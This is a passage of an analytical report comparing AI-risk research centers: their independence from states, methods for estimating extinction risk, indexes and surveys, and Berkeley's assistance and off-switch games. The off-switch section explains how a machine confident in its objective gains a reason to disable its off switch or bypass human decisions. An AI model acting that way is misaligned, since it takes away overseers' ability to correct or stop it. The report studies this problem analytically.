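2. The state has an interest in some of the answers, because it wants to build AGI and uses AI for surveillance.
3. Researchers avoid conclusions that could lead a body with such power to punish them.
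4. Outsiders cannot see which conclusions they avoided.
5. Outsiders therefore cannot treat anything the center publishes as independent.

The first premise is largely true of the Institute of Automation and probably true of Beijing-AISI. But it proves little on its own, because Oxford had the same powers over FHI. Someone can close almost any center, except perhaps one funded entirely by an endowment.

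The second premise is true of some subjects and not others. The Chinese state has an obvious interest in how people judge its surveillance or its plans for AGI. It has no evident reason to prefer one theory of machine consciousness to another, or to want researchers to underestimate the danger of a machine that could overthrow the Party too. Its interest in AGI gives it a motive to dislike calls for delay, but Zeng has made such calls anyway. The third premise therefore has at least one exception, even on a subject the state cares about.

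The argument depends most on the third premise. It is plausible for subjects on which Chinese academics know that criticism can end a career, but much weaker for open scientific questions, where boldness can bring prestige. If Zeng publicly attacked a national AI policy even once and kept his posts, that would be stronger evidence against the premise than any number of warnings about extinction. The fourth premise is true, but it also applies to researchers who are afraid of donors.

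How much to trust Zeng's centers depends on the subject. Readers have no special reason to doubt what the centers publish about alignment methods or the moral status of AI. But because criticizing Chinese AI policy would be risky for the centers, their praise of it is weak evidence that the policy is good, and any criticism would be unusually strong evidence that it is flawed.

Defenders of such centers can reply that being close to the state gives the centers influence over it. The Party and the ministries decide how China develops AI, and they mostly take advice from people they have chosen. An adviser who attacks them in public is likely to lose access to them. Someone who wants Chinese AI to be safer may therefore achieve more as a trusted adviser than as an outside critic. Zeng's committee seats fit this strategy, whether or not he sees them that way.

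Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked with Zeng on similar terms. The two chair a research network under an international alliance of science organizations that the Academy helped to found. Their joint statement, AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), says researchers should be "neutral", keep a critical spirit and report ethical risks, but also help make policy. It does not say what they should do if a government rejects their warnings. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also lists the two first among its contributors. The conference has its headquarters in Beijing and grew out of an annual event that the Chinese government organizes, so Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge scholar, has accepted some closeness to the Chinese state in return for a chance to be heard in China.

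According to this reply, an adviser gives up some independence, but the exchange is worthwhile. That depends on how much influence the adviser gets. If officials follow Zeng's advice only when they already agree with it, he has given up the freedom to criticize and received little in return. His bargaining position is also weak, because the government has eight institutions in its safety network and can consult another one instead.

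Advisers in Britain and America make the same exchange but risk less. A Cambridge researcher who falls out with ministers may lose invitations to Whitehall, but keeps the university post and can publish the advice the ministers rejected. Zeng's university and the ministries he advises are parts of the same state, so if he fell out badly enough with one, he could not count on the other to protect him.

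## Studying risk by argument, expert judgement, surveys and indexes

Outsiders can rarely see the pressure that a donor or government puts on a research center, but they can check its methods. Methods matter in this field because nobody has observed human extinction or a superintelligence, so researchers must use indirect evidence. FHI relied heavily on philosophical and mathematical argument, while CSER has also collected and combined expert judgements. Zeng's centers compare published principles and national policies, and have surveyed opinion in China.

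### A limit on natural extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), the Oxford researchers Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord (of FHI) and Bonsall asked how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes in any one year. They worked from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The more obvious method, adding up the estimated probabilities of hazards such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, leaves out any hazard that nobody has discovered.

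They assumed that the yearly risk of natural extinction, μ, has been constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species. The probability of surviving for at least t years is then e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 1,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−200), which is effectively zero. At 1 in 14,000 the chance is about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten. The researchers treated 1 in 14,000 as a strict upper bound on μ and 1 in 87,000 as a looser one. Both bounds are lower if humanity is older than 200,000 years.

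| Length of the survival record | Looser bound (survival had a 1 in 10 chance) | Strict bound (survival had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years: modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| 315,000 years: modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 1 in 137,000 per year | 1 in 23,000 per year |
| 2 million years: the whole genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 per year | 1 in 140,000 per year |

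With the shortest record, the risk per century is below about 0.7% on the strict bound and 0.1% on the looser one. These are upper limits, not estimates, because a long record of survival is compatible with any lower risk, including zero. The one in a million is the probability that humanity would have survived if the risk were 1 in 14,000, not the probability that the true risk is higher than that. Calculating the second probability from the first requires a view about which risks were plausible to begin with, although only someone almost certain of a high risk beforehand would still believe in it after seeing the survival record.

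A more serious difficulty is that only a species that has survived can examine its own record. If humans needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world had been. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

To correct for it, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors added a second event, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then considered only those histories in which this moment comes before extinction. In their simplest model it arrives by chance, at a constant yearly rate θ, and the likelihood of a given extinction risk becomes

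e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))]

The first factor is the original likelihood and the bracket is the correction. If science tends to develop quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the original bounds barely change. The slower science develops, the larger the bracket, but it never exceeds 1 + μt. The largest possible correction moves the strict bound only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

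The correction is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that ever develop science must do so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and needs a million years to develop science. The rare species that succeed will have taken about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a short record of survival. Human scientists find a long one, which suggests that they don't live in such a world.

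This reasoning fails if science cannot develop early. In another of the paper's models, a species needs a fixed time τ to develop science. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, a 200,000-year record would provide only 5,000 years of evidence, and the strict bound would weaken to about 1 in 360 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because nearly all biological and cultural change involves some chance. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is good evidence that the timing of culture varies, but weaker evidence that the timing of science does, since people can make art for a very long time without learning to date fossils. In illustrating the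 model, they also give the chance of surviving 200,000 years with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 200 million. The correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, though the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

The comparison with other species is more persuasive, because the fate of other mammals has little to do with whether humans can do science. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year. That rate and the survival of *Homo erectus* for more than 1.7 million years are both consistent with the bounds.

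The method therefore yields a substantial result from very little data, but only for hazards that have stayed the same or declined. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI have no 200,000-year record, so the paper has to rely on guesses to argue that they are more dangerous than natural hazards. It takes President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even, then supposes that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. This puts the risk of extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000 or higher, more than four times the strict bound. If the share were 0.01%, the lower end of the range would fall below that bound. The bound also covers only extinction, while Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of potential.

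### Horizon scanning at CSER

When there is no long record to reason from, researchers can ask experts. Confident or senior people dominate unstructured discussion, and others follow them. The Delphi technique reduces this problem by having experts give their judgements anonymously, learn what the others think, and judge again. A horizon scan uses the technique to look for little-noticed developments that may soon become important.

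CSER's researchers led a scan of biological engineering in 2017 and another in 2020. For the second, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, brought together 38 participants from 13 countries on six continents. It went through four stages:

1. The participants proposed 83 issues that they considered novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact.
2. They scored each issue anonymously out of 1,000 and recorded whether they had heard of it before. The scores reduced the list to 41.
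3. They discussed those 41 issues at a workshop.
4. They scored them again, and the scan published 20.

The 20 issues include gene drives in farming, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, and the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain. According to one entry, rich donors increasingly decide what biologists study, with less of a public mandate than governments have. This finding is awkward for the center, which depends on donations. Another entry covers the risk that states could misuse DNA databases, with China's collection of blood samples from Uighurs and the FBI's search of a consumer database as examples.

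Kemp and colleagues sorted the final list only by when they expected the issues to matter: five within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six later. They did not rank the issues, because they thought small differences in score would give a false impression of precision. The way scores are combined can also affect which issues are kept. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, which used a similar method, turned each person's scores into ranks before averaging them. This stops someone who gives everything 900 from having more influence than someone who rarely goes above 300.

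A horizon scan can show that informed people from different fields consider an issue worth watching, but not which risks are largest. Because novel issues score higher, a familiar danger such as nuclear war would score poorly however likely it was. The participants also gave no probabilities of specific events happening by specific dates, so nobody can later calculate their accuracy.

The track record of these scans is hard to judge. Kemp and colleagues report that conservation scans identified microplastics as an issue about six years before the public noticed, and that the 2017 scan listed technologies that researchers later used to develop COVID-19 vaccines. But they don't say how many earlier issues came to nothing, and a method that produces 20 issues at a time will be right about some of them by luck.

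The results also depend on who takes part. The 2020 list differed substantially from the one in Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, whose 27 participants all came from Britain and the United States. Kemp and colleagues attribute the difference to a more diverse panel, better methods, a broader definition of the field and changes in research. Because all four changed together, readers can't tell how much of the new list reflects new developments in biology. The panels were also not independent, as 18 of the 2020 paper's 36 authors had also written the earlier one.

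### Expert judgement about AI

AI experts have given their judgement in much the same way, though CSER did not run the largest recent exercise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, according to a summary by Noetel, a co-author.

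If the 24 risks were independent, these answers would put the chance of at least one catastrophe above 70%. The risks surely overlap, so the answers imply a lower figure than that. But people who rate risks one at a time may not notice the combined chance their answers imply, and repeated rounds cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares.

CSER's closest recent counterpart is the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng led jointly. It reviews the risks from the most capable AI systems and uses 22 indicators in six areas to assess how well 24 countries have prepared for them. It finds countries strongest in laws and institutions and weakest in technical safety, checking compliance, and accountability. For example, two thirds have reasonably stable arrangements for setting technical standards, but only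 six have such arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

The report is cautious about existential risk. It includes loss of control over AI, deception and self-replication among its five groups of risks, but says researchers don't yet understand the conditions that could set off such a catastrophe. It recommends testing systems for dangerous abilities before release and keeping the option of shutting them down. It leaves out military AI, although Zeng had made weapons a main subject of his speech to the Security Council.

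The report's writing group comes from Renmin University, Beijing-AISI, the conference's own staff and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has no members from Cambridge, and the report gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's affiliation only as the University of Cambridge, so this is not a CSER study. Outside experts supplied material or comments. They include academics from several countries and employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, companies that would have to follow any rules resulting from the report. Unlike in a horizon scan, readers cannot see how the writers weighed these contributions or who disagreed.

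### Comparing AI principles

Zeng's group had by then been comparing documents for eight years. By 2018, companies, governments and professional societies had published dozens of lists of AI principles. Zeng and two colleagues at the Institute of Automation built an online platform to compare these lists a few months before he led the drafting of Beijing's own. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, describes its purpose as finding out how far the lists share values, where they differ, and how they complete one another.

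*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) describes the first version, which covered 27 documents: 13 from academic and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry. The researchers chose ten topics, including fairness, privacy, safety, and AGI or superintelligence, and picked keywords for each by hand. They then found related terms with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. The program ranked candidates by their similarity to each keyword, and the researchers went down the list until they reached a word whose meaning was obviously different.

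A document counted as covering a topic if it used any of the topic's words even once. By this measure, one document covered all ten topics. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, an initiative hosted on the Institute of Automation's website, covered eight and tied for seventh place. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote more about security and less about accountability.

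This method can show quickly, and in a way others can repeat, which subjects a large number of documents mention, but not what the documents say about them. A document that dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would count as covering it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that "race" can refer to an arms race or to discrimination, and that "transparency" may be a way of making AI fair or of keeping it under control.

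The comparison of governments with companies is even weaker, because it depends on four government documents, two from the same Japanese ministry and none from China. The researchers marked differences as significant when chance alone would produce them less than 5% of the time. But ten topics and three pairs of groups allow thirty comparisons, so one or two would probably pass that test even if the groups did not differ.

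The paper ends with three recommendations: that companies and academics pay more attention to safety, that more principles address AGI and superintelligence, and that principles move from a human-centered design to a "harmonious" one that treats future AI as a living system. The document count supports the second recommendation, since few of the documents mention AGI or superintelligence. The third is Zeng's own philosophy, which a keyword count can't establish. The Ethics Center now says that the purpose of linking principles is "Optimizing Symbiosis".

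The collection has since grown to more than 100 documents. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) uses it to argue that different cultures are already converging on shared values, such as fairness, transparency and human dignity. Younas, who has worked as a researcher at CLAI, bases this on his "own interpretive reading" of the platform's keywords and reports no counts. He sees the similarities between many of the documents as evidence of dialogue between cultures. They could just as well mean that later authors copied earlier ones, or that they chose words like "fairness" that are vague enough for two governments to accept even if they disagree about whether the police should scan faces in the street.

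### The AGILE index

An index goes further than a comparison of documents by combining many different facts about a country into one score. CLAI and the Ethics Center published the first edition of the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE index, in February 2024, covering 14 countries. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found for this report, covers 40. Four of Zeng's centers published it, with Beijing-AISI and the key laboratory joining the original two.

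The 2025 edition has 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions and then into four pillars. The first pillar measures how developed a country's AI is, using research papers, patents, data centers and investment. The second covers the conditions for governance, including how many AI incidents a country has had. The third records whether a country has instruments such as a national strategy, an AI law and a supervisory body. The fourth, called effectiveness, includes public trust in AI, women's share of AI research, open-source software and the number of papers on AI governance.

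The researchers put the numerical data on a common scale. They subtract the average for all countries from each country's figure, divide by the spread, multiply by 25 and add 50, then limit the result to between 0 and 100. Where a country's size matters, they average the total with a figure per person or relative to the economy. They score policy questions more simply. For example, a country gets 100 for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a published draft and 0 for neither.

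They then average the indicators within each dimension, the dimensions within each pillar, and finally the four pillars. This gives an indicator more weight when its dimension has fewer indicators or its pillar has fewer dimensions.

| Part of the index | Weight in the total score |
|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | 12.5% |
| General quality of government and digital development | 12.5% |
| Each of the three dimensions of AI development | 8.3% |
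| Each of the five dimensions of effectiveness | 5% |
| Each of the seven dimensions of governance instruments | 3.6% |
| Whether the country has a comprehensive AI law | 1.2% |

These are nominal weights, calculated from the averaging rule. An item on which countries hardly differ affects the ranking less than its weight suggests, and having a national AI strategy has no effect because all 40 countries have one. Even so, no argument about governance explains why recorded incidents should count ten times as much as a comprehensive law, a weight that results from the second pillar having only two dimensions and the third having seven.

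The incident figures are also the least reliable, because they come from databases that depend heavily on news reports, many of them in English. A country whose press is free to investigate companies and the police will have more recorded incidents than one without such a press, and will score lower on the index as a result. The researchers compare the number of incidents with the size of the economy, but that doesn't correct for censorship.

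Missing data raise a similar problem. If the researchers have last year's figure, they multiply it by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise they use the country's score on related indicators, which assumes that it does about as well on the missing indicator as on the related ones. The final table doesn't show which figures are estimates.

Zeng and colleagues start from the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, but the index's total score adds the two instead of comparing them. A country with advanced AI and weak rules can therefore score as well as one with modest AI and strong rules. The report addresses gaps between the two separately, by sorting countries into types, and names Ireland, Israel and New Zealand among those where governance lags behind. This classification fits the principle better than the ranking does.

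The ranking nevertheless attracts the most attention. In the first edition, the United States came first with just over 70 points and China second with 68.5, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). They swapped places in 2025. The researchers attribute this mainly to America's more lenient approach to AI legislation, such as the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which lowered the country's score.

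That explanation is hard to reconcile with the method. The report's appendix still uses the United States as its example of a country scoring 100 for comprehensive AI law. Even if that score had dropped to zero, the direct loss would have been about 1.2 points, less than the previous year's gap between the two countries. Other changes must have contributed, such as new data, different indicators or the 26 added countries, which altered the averages that every score depends on.

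The index also lists its funders, a national science and technology program and Beijing's science commission. At least one project that carries CLAI's name therefore had Chinese state money, and it ranked China first. That is a reason to examine the method, but it doesn't prove bias, since the same group had put the United States first a year earlier. Another Chinese index, described in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), also puts the United States ahead. The order of the top two depends so much on choices about weights and data that neither ranking is strong evidence of which country governs AI better.

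Other index makers face the same difficulties and have dealt with some of them more openly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) states that it doesn't measure whether policies work, and its makers had outsiders audit its statistics and test how robust its results were. The AGILE methods appendix describes neither an outside audit nor a test of how different weights would change the ranking. Calling the fourth pillar "effectiveness" adds to the problem, because public trust in AI might show that governance is working or that people haven't heard about its failures.

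CLAI and the Ethics Center have also adapted the index to safety. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) covers 40 countries and devotes one of its six pillars to preventing existential risk. It found most countries poorly prepared for long-term dangers. Zeng wrote in the introduction that the purpose was to help countries see their own weaknesses, not to sort them into "paragons or laggards". An index can do that fairly well, since a government that learns it has no way to report AI accidents can act on this whatever its rank. The 2026 report with Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in this direction. It places countries in broad tiers on each indicator and does not rank them.

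### The 2023 survey on pausing AI

Documents and indexes record what governments and organizations have adopted, which may differ from what people think. In 2023 CLAI and the Ethics Center ran an online survey to find out what people in China thought of that year's open letter on pausing AI, which Zeng had signed. They had 566 anonymous answers by 4 April, within a week of the date they give for the letter. The results appeared in CLAI's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, with Zeng as first author.

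In the survey, 27.39% of respondents supported a pause of at least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models. A pause was opposed by 30.57%, while 29.51% did not believe it would work. On another question, 90.81% agreed that an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in services to society.

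The speed was valuable because few people outside China knew how its researchers had reacted. But the report doesn't explain how the respondents heard about the questionnaire or who chose to answer it. They were probably far from typical, as 92.05% already knew about very large AI models and many worked in AI. The results from these 566 people therefore can't be generalized to China, or even to Chinese AI researchers. Even a random sample of this size would have had a margin of error of almost four percentage points, more than the gap between all supporters of a pause (33.04%) and its opponents.

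The pause question also combined whether a pause is desirable with whether it would work. Respondents who wanted a pause but doubted it would work had to choose one answer, so the 29.51% may include some of them as well as firm opponents. The question about mandatory frameworks was too easy to agree with because it didn't specify what a framework would require, who would enforce it or what it would cost. The report calls the result a consensus and infers that even opponents of a pause see such frameworks as the key to the problem, although these respondents had only said they supported them.

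Some of the numbers cannot be right as printed:

- The four answers on a pause add up to 93.12%. The other 6.88%, or 39 people, are unexplained.
- The report says first that 45.71% of the opponents worked on large models, and later that 45.71% of the people who worked on large models were opponents.
- It attributes one opinion, that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, to 0.15% of participants. One person out of 566 is 0.18%.

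Some arithmetic can resolve the second of these. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of people is 45.71% of 173. But 32 out of 70 is 45.71%, and 57 out of 70 is 81.43%, the share of large-model researchers who favored mandatory frameworks. The survey therefore probably included 70 such researchers, of whom 32 opposed a pause. If so, they made up only about 18% of all opponents, and the first description greatly exaggerates how much of the opposition came from people with a professional interest in large models. Most of the other percentages do correspond to whole numbers of people, so the errors look like careless writing rather than invented data.

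### A survey of students a year later

In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024) asked similar questions of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the most prestigious in China. In *Survey*, they explain their method in much more detail. They recruited through online forums open only to current students, paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan, and used payment accounts and internet addresses to exclude outsiders and repeated answers. They took much of their wording from American surveys so that they could compare the results.

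| | CLAI and the Ethics Center, 2023 | Corvino and Li, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 566 people across China | 1,028 students at two universities |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Student-only online forums |
| For a pause | 33.04%, including those who would pause all large models | 35.16% |
| Against a pause | 30.57% | 43.29% |
| Other answers | 29.51% doubted it would work | 21% neutral or uncertain |
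| For regulation | 90.81% for mandatory frameworks | 85.3% for government regulation |

Different answer options alone could explain why opposition to a pause was almost 13 points higher among the students than in the survey a year earlier. The students could not answer that a pause would not work, so those who thought so had to choose another answer. The two surveys also asked different groups of people. Support for a pause and for regulation was similar in both surveys, which is modest evidence that the CLAI result was not just an accident of its sample.

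The student survey is more informative about existential risk because it asked about that risk directly. 17.32% of students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. They ranked AI with the wrong goals as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But existential risk received the second-most first-place votes for the most worrying risk from AI. These answers are compatible, since someone can think extinction is unlikely and still consider it the worst thing AI might do. The survey suggests that Zeng's warnings are a minority view among the students most likely to run Chinese institutions later.

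Surveillance and loss of privacy came first in that question, with 26.64% of first-place votes. Corvino and Li warn that fear of the authorities may have led some students to give safe answers. The survey was anonymous, but respondents had to provide an account on WeChat, the messaging and payment app, to be paid. Such fear would probably have lowered the figure for surveillance and raised the 85.3% who wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. But an American poll that Corvino and Li cite found 82% in favor of regulation, so fear isn't needed to explain the Chinese figure.

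## Building AI that respects human interests: Berkeley's models and Beijing's

CHAI at Berkeley and Zeng's group at the Institute of Automation in Beijing have both worked on how to build a machine that takes people's interests into account, mostly using models small enough that a reader can follow every move. In Berkeley's models, a machine is uncertain what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. In Beijing's, a machine works out what others can see, or how they would fare, and uses this to keep them from harm.

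### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behavior, is flawed as a method of value alignment because the system adopts the person's goals as its own. A robot that watched someone get coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the robot a fixed objective, to get the person whatever the person wants, and leaves it to learn what that is. Later papers mostly call this setup an assistance game.

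The game has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, s
- a set of actions for each player, a_H and a_R
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the person cares about
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. Both players know the probability of each value of θ, but only the human sees the actual value. At each step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of γ^t × R over all steps t. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, even though neither is programmed to do so.

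In an example from the paper, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would learn only that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, the robot could have concluded that the two are about equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50.

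The person thus gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second. Over both rounds, making paperclips is worth 92θ and making one of each is worth 51, so making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that people do not always teach best by acting as an expert would alone, which is how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes they act.

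This works only if the robot knows that it is being taught. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what the person would have done with other goals. A robot that expects to be taught would rule out a θ of 0.52 after seeing two paperclips, which would be a mistake if the person was just making what they liked.

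Games in which two players have different information are usually very hard to solve. The 2016 paper showed that an assistance game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, who needs to track only the state and the robot's belief about θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

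### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017, the same four researchers asked whether making the machine uncertain about its objective would remove that reason.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The person knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only probabilities. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

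- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to a person who never errs:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person lets the good action happen and stops the bad one. The robot benefits from the person's knowledge, as a doctor benefits from a test result before operating, so it doesn't need to value obedience in order to defer.

Suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking a good action loses 10, with probability 0.6e, and allowing a bad one loses 10, with probability 0.4e. Deferring is then worth 6 − 6e − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the person is choosing at random, and deferring is worth 1, half as much as acting. The robot therefore has a reason to wait only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth, which would not be true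 of a switch that lightning might trip at random.

For any probability p that the action is good, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is therefore better when e, the person's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − p, the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring beats acting if the person errs less than |
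|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never |

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming a person allows an action worth U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). Here e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, and a person with a larger β is less reliable. With β = 5, the person in the example errs about 12% of the time and deferring is worth 4.8.

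They also derived a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, E[ ] is the average over the robot's belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of human judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

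### When the machine is sure

The table also illustrates the best-known objection to this approach. As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less by deferring and tolerates fewer human errors. A superintelligence that had studied people for years might be 99.9% sure what they wanted and know that they make mistakes more than one time in a thousand. It would then have a reason to disable the switch. Waiting may also reduce the payoff, and at 99% certainty a reduction of more than 0.1 would make acting better than waiting.

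Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this themselves. If the robot is completely certain of the person's preferences, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also found that a machine must be uncertain about the person's preferences to refrain from disabling its off switch. Their model allows for several kinds of human error and includes a cost for communication.

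One reply is that a machine should not always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge whether the car is doing it. If a machine is justifiably certain that it is doing what people want, they have little reason to stop it. Designers should therefore make a machine's uncertainty match the evidence. In simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as a correct calculation would make it. Extra doubt strengthened its reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

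Another reply is that a person may know facts the machine doesn't. A robot that knew someone's preferences perfectly could still do something disastrous because it had missed a fact, so it would have a reason to wait. But this reason weakens as machines come to know more than people, which is when an off switch matters most.

Neither reply helps with a machine that is certain and wrong. If its designers left what a person values out of the possibilities it considers, no amount of evidence will correct it, and it may become more confident in the best of the wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such faulty models to later work. They also pointed out that the robot in their game can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself whether to act.

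*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the normal distribution and the error formula above typically unrealistic. But the robot still acts on its own beliefs, so the more general result can't protect people if those beliefs are wrong.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) instead models a machine that repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask. The original game is a special case with a single decision. The machine learns to defer from its rewards and needs no built-in doubt about what people want, which avoids the problem of vanishing doubt. However, the designers must then choose rewards that produce the right behavior, and assistance games were originally proposed because this is difficult.

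### Learning to help, and when to ask

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell, raised the number to more than 10^400. In its game, set in a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house out of blocks and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct move and lose one for each wrong move.

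With a standard reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7.2% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's moves and which blocks will earn points. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to choose what to do.

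On houses not used in training, a simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the plan with 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person took 158 actions, and together they completed 79.8%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest.

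This is good evidence that a machine can usefully infer complicated goals from what people do, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the game has no off switch and players can undo a misplaced block.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), another Berkeley paper co-authored by Russell, deals with mistakes that nobody can undo. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees essentially try every kind of behavior, which is dangerous when one of them is driving off a cliff. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. They proved that both the number of questions and the agent's regret, the total reward it loses through imperfect decisions, grow more slowly than the time it spends working.

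The agent therefore asks for help less and less often. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, it would ask 1,000 times in the first million steps but only 10,000 times in the first hundred million. Declining deference was a problem in the off-switch game, but it is the goal here because the agent is supposed to become self-sufficient. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over safely between situations that look alike and that the mentor gives good advice, but a superintelligence might have no such mentor.

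### Spiking networks and BrainCog

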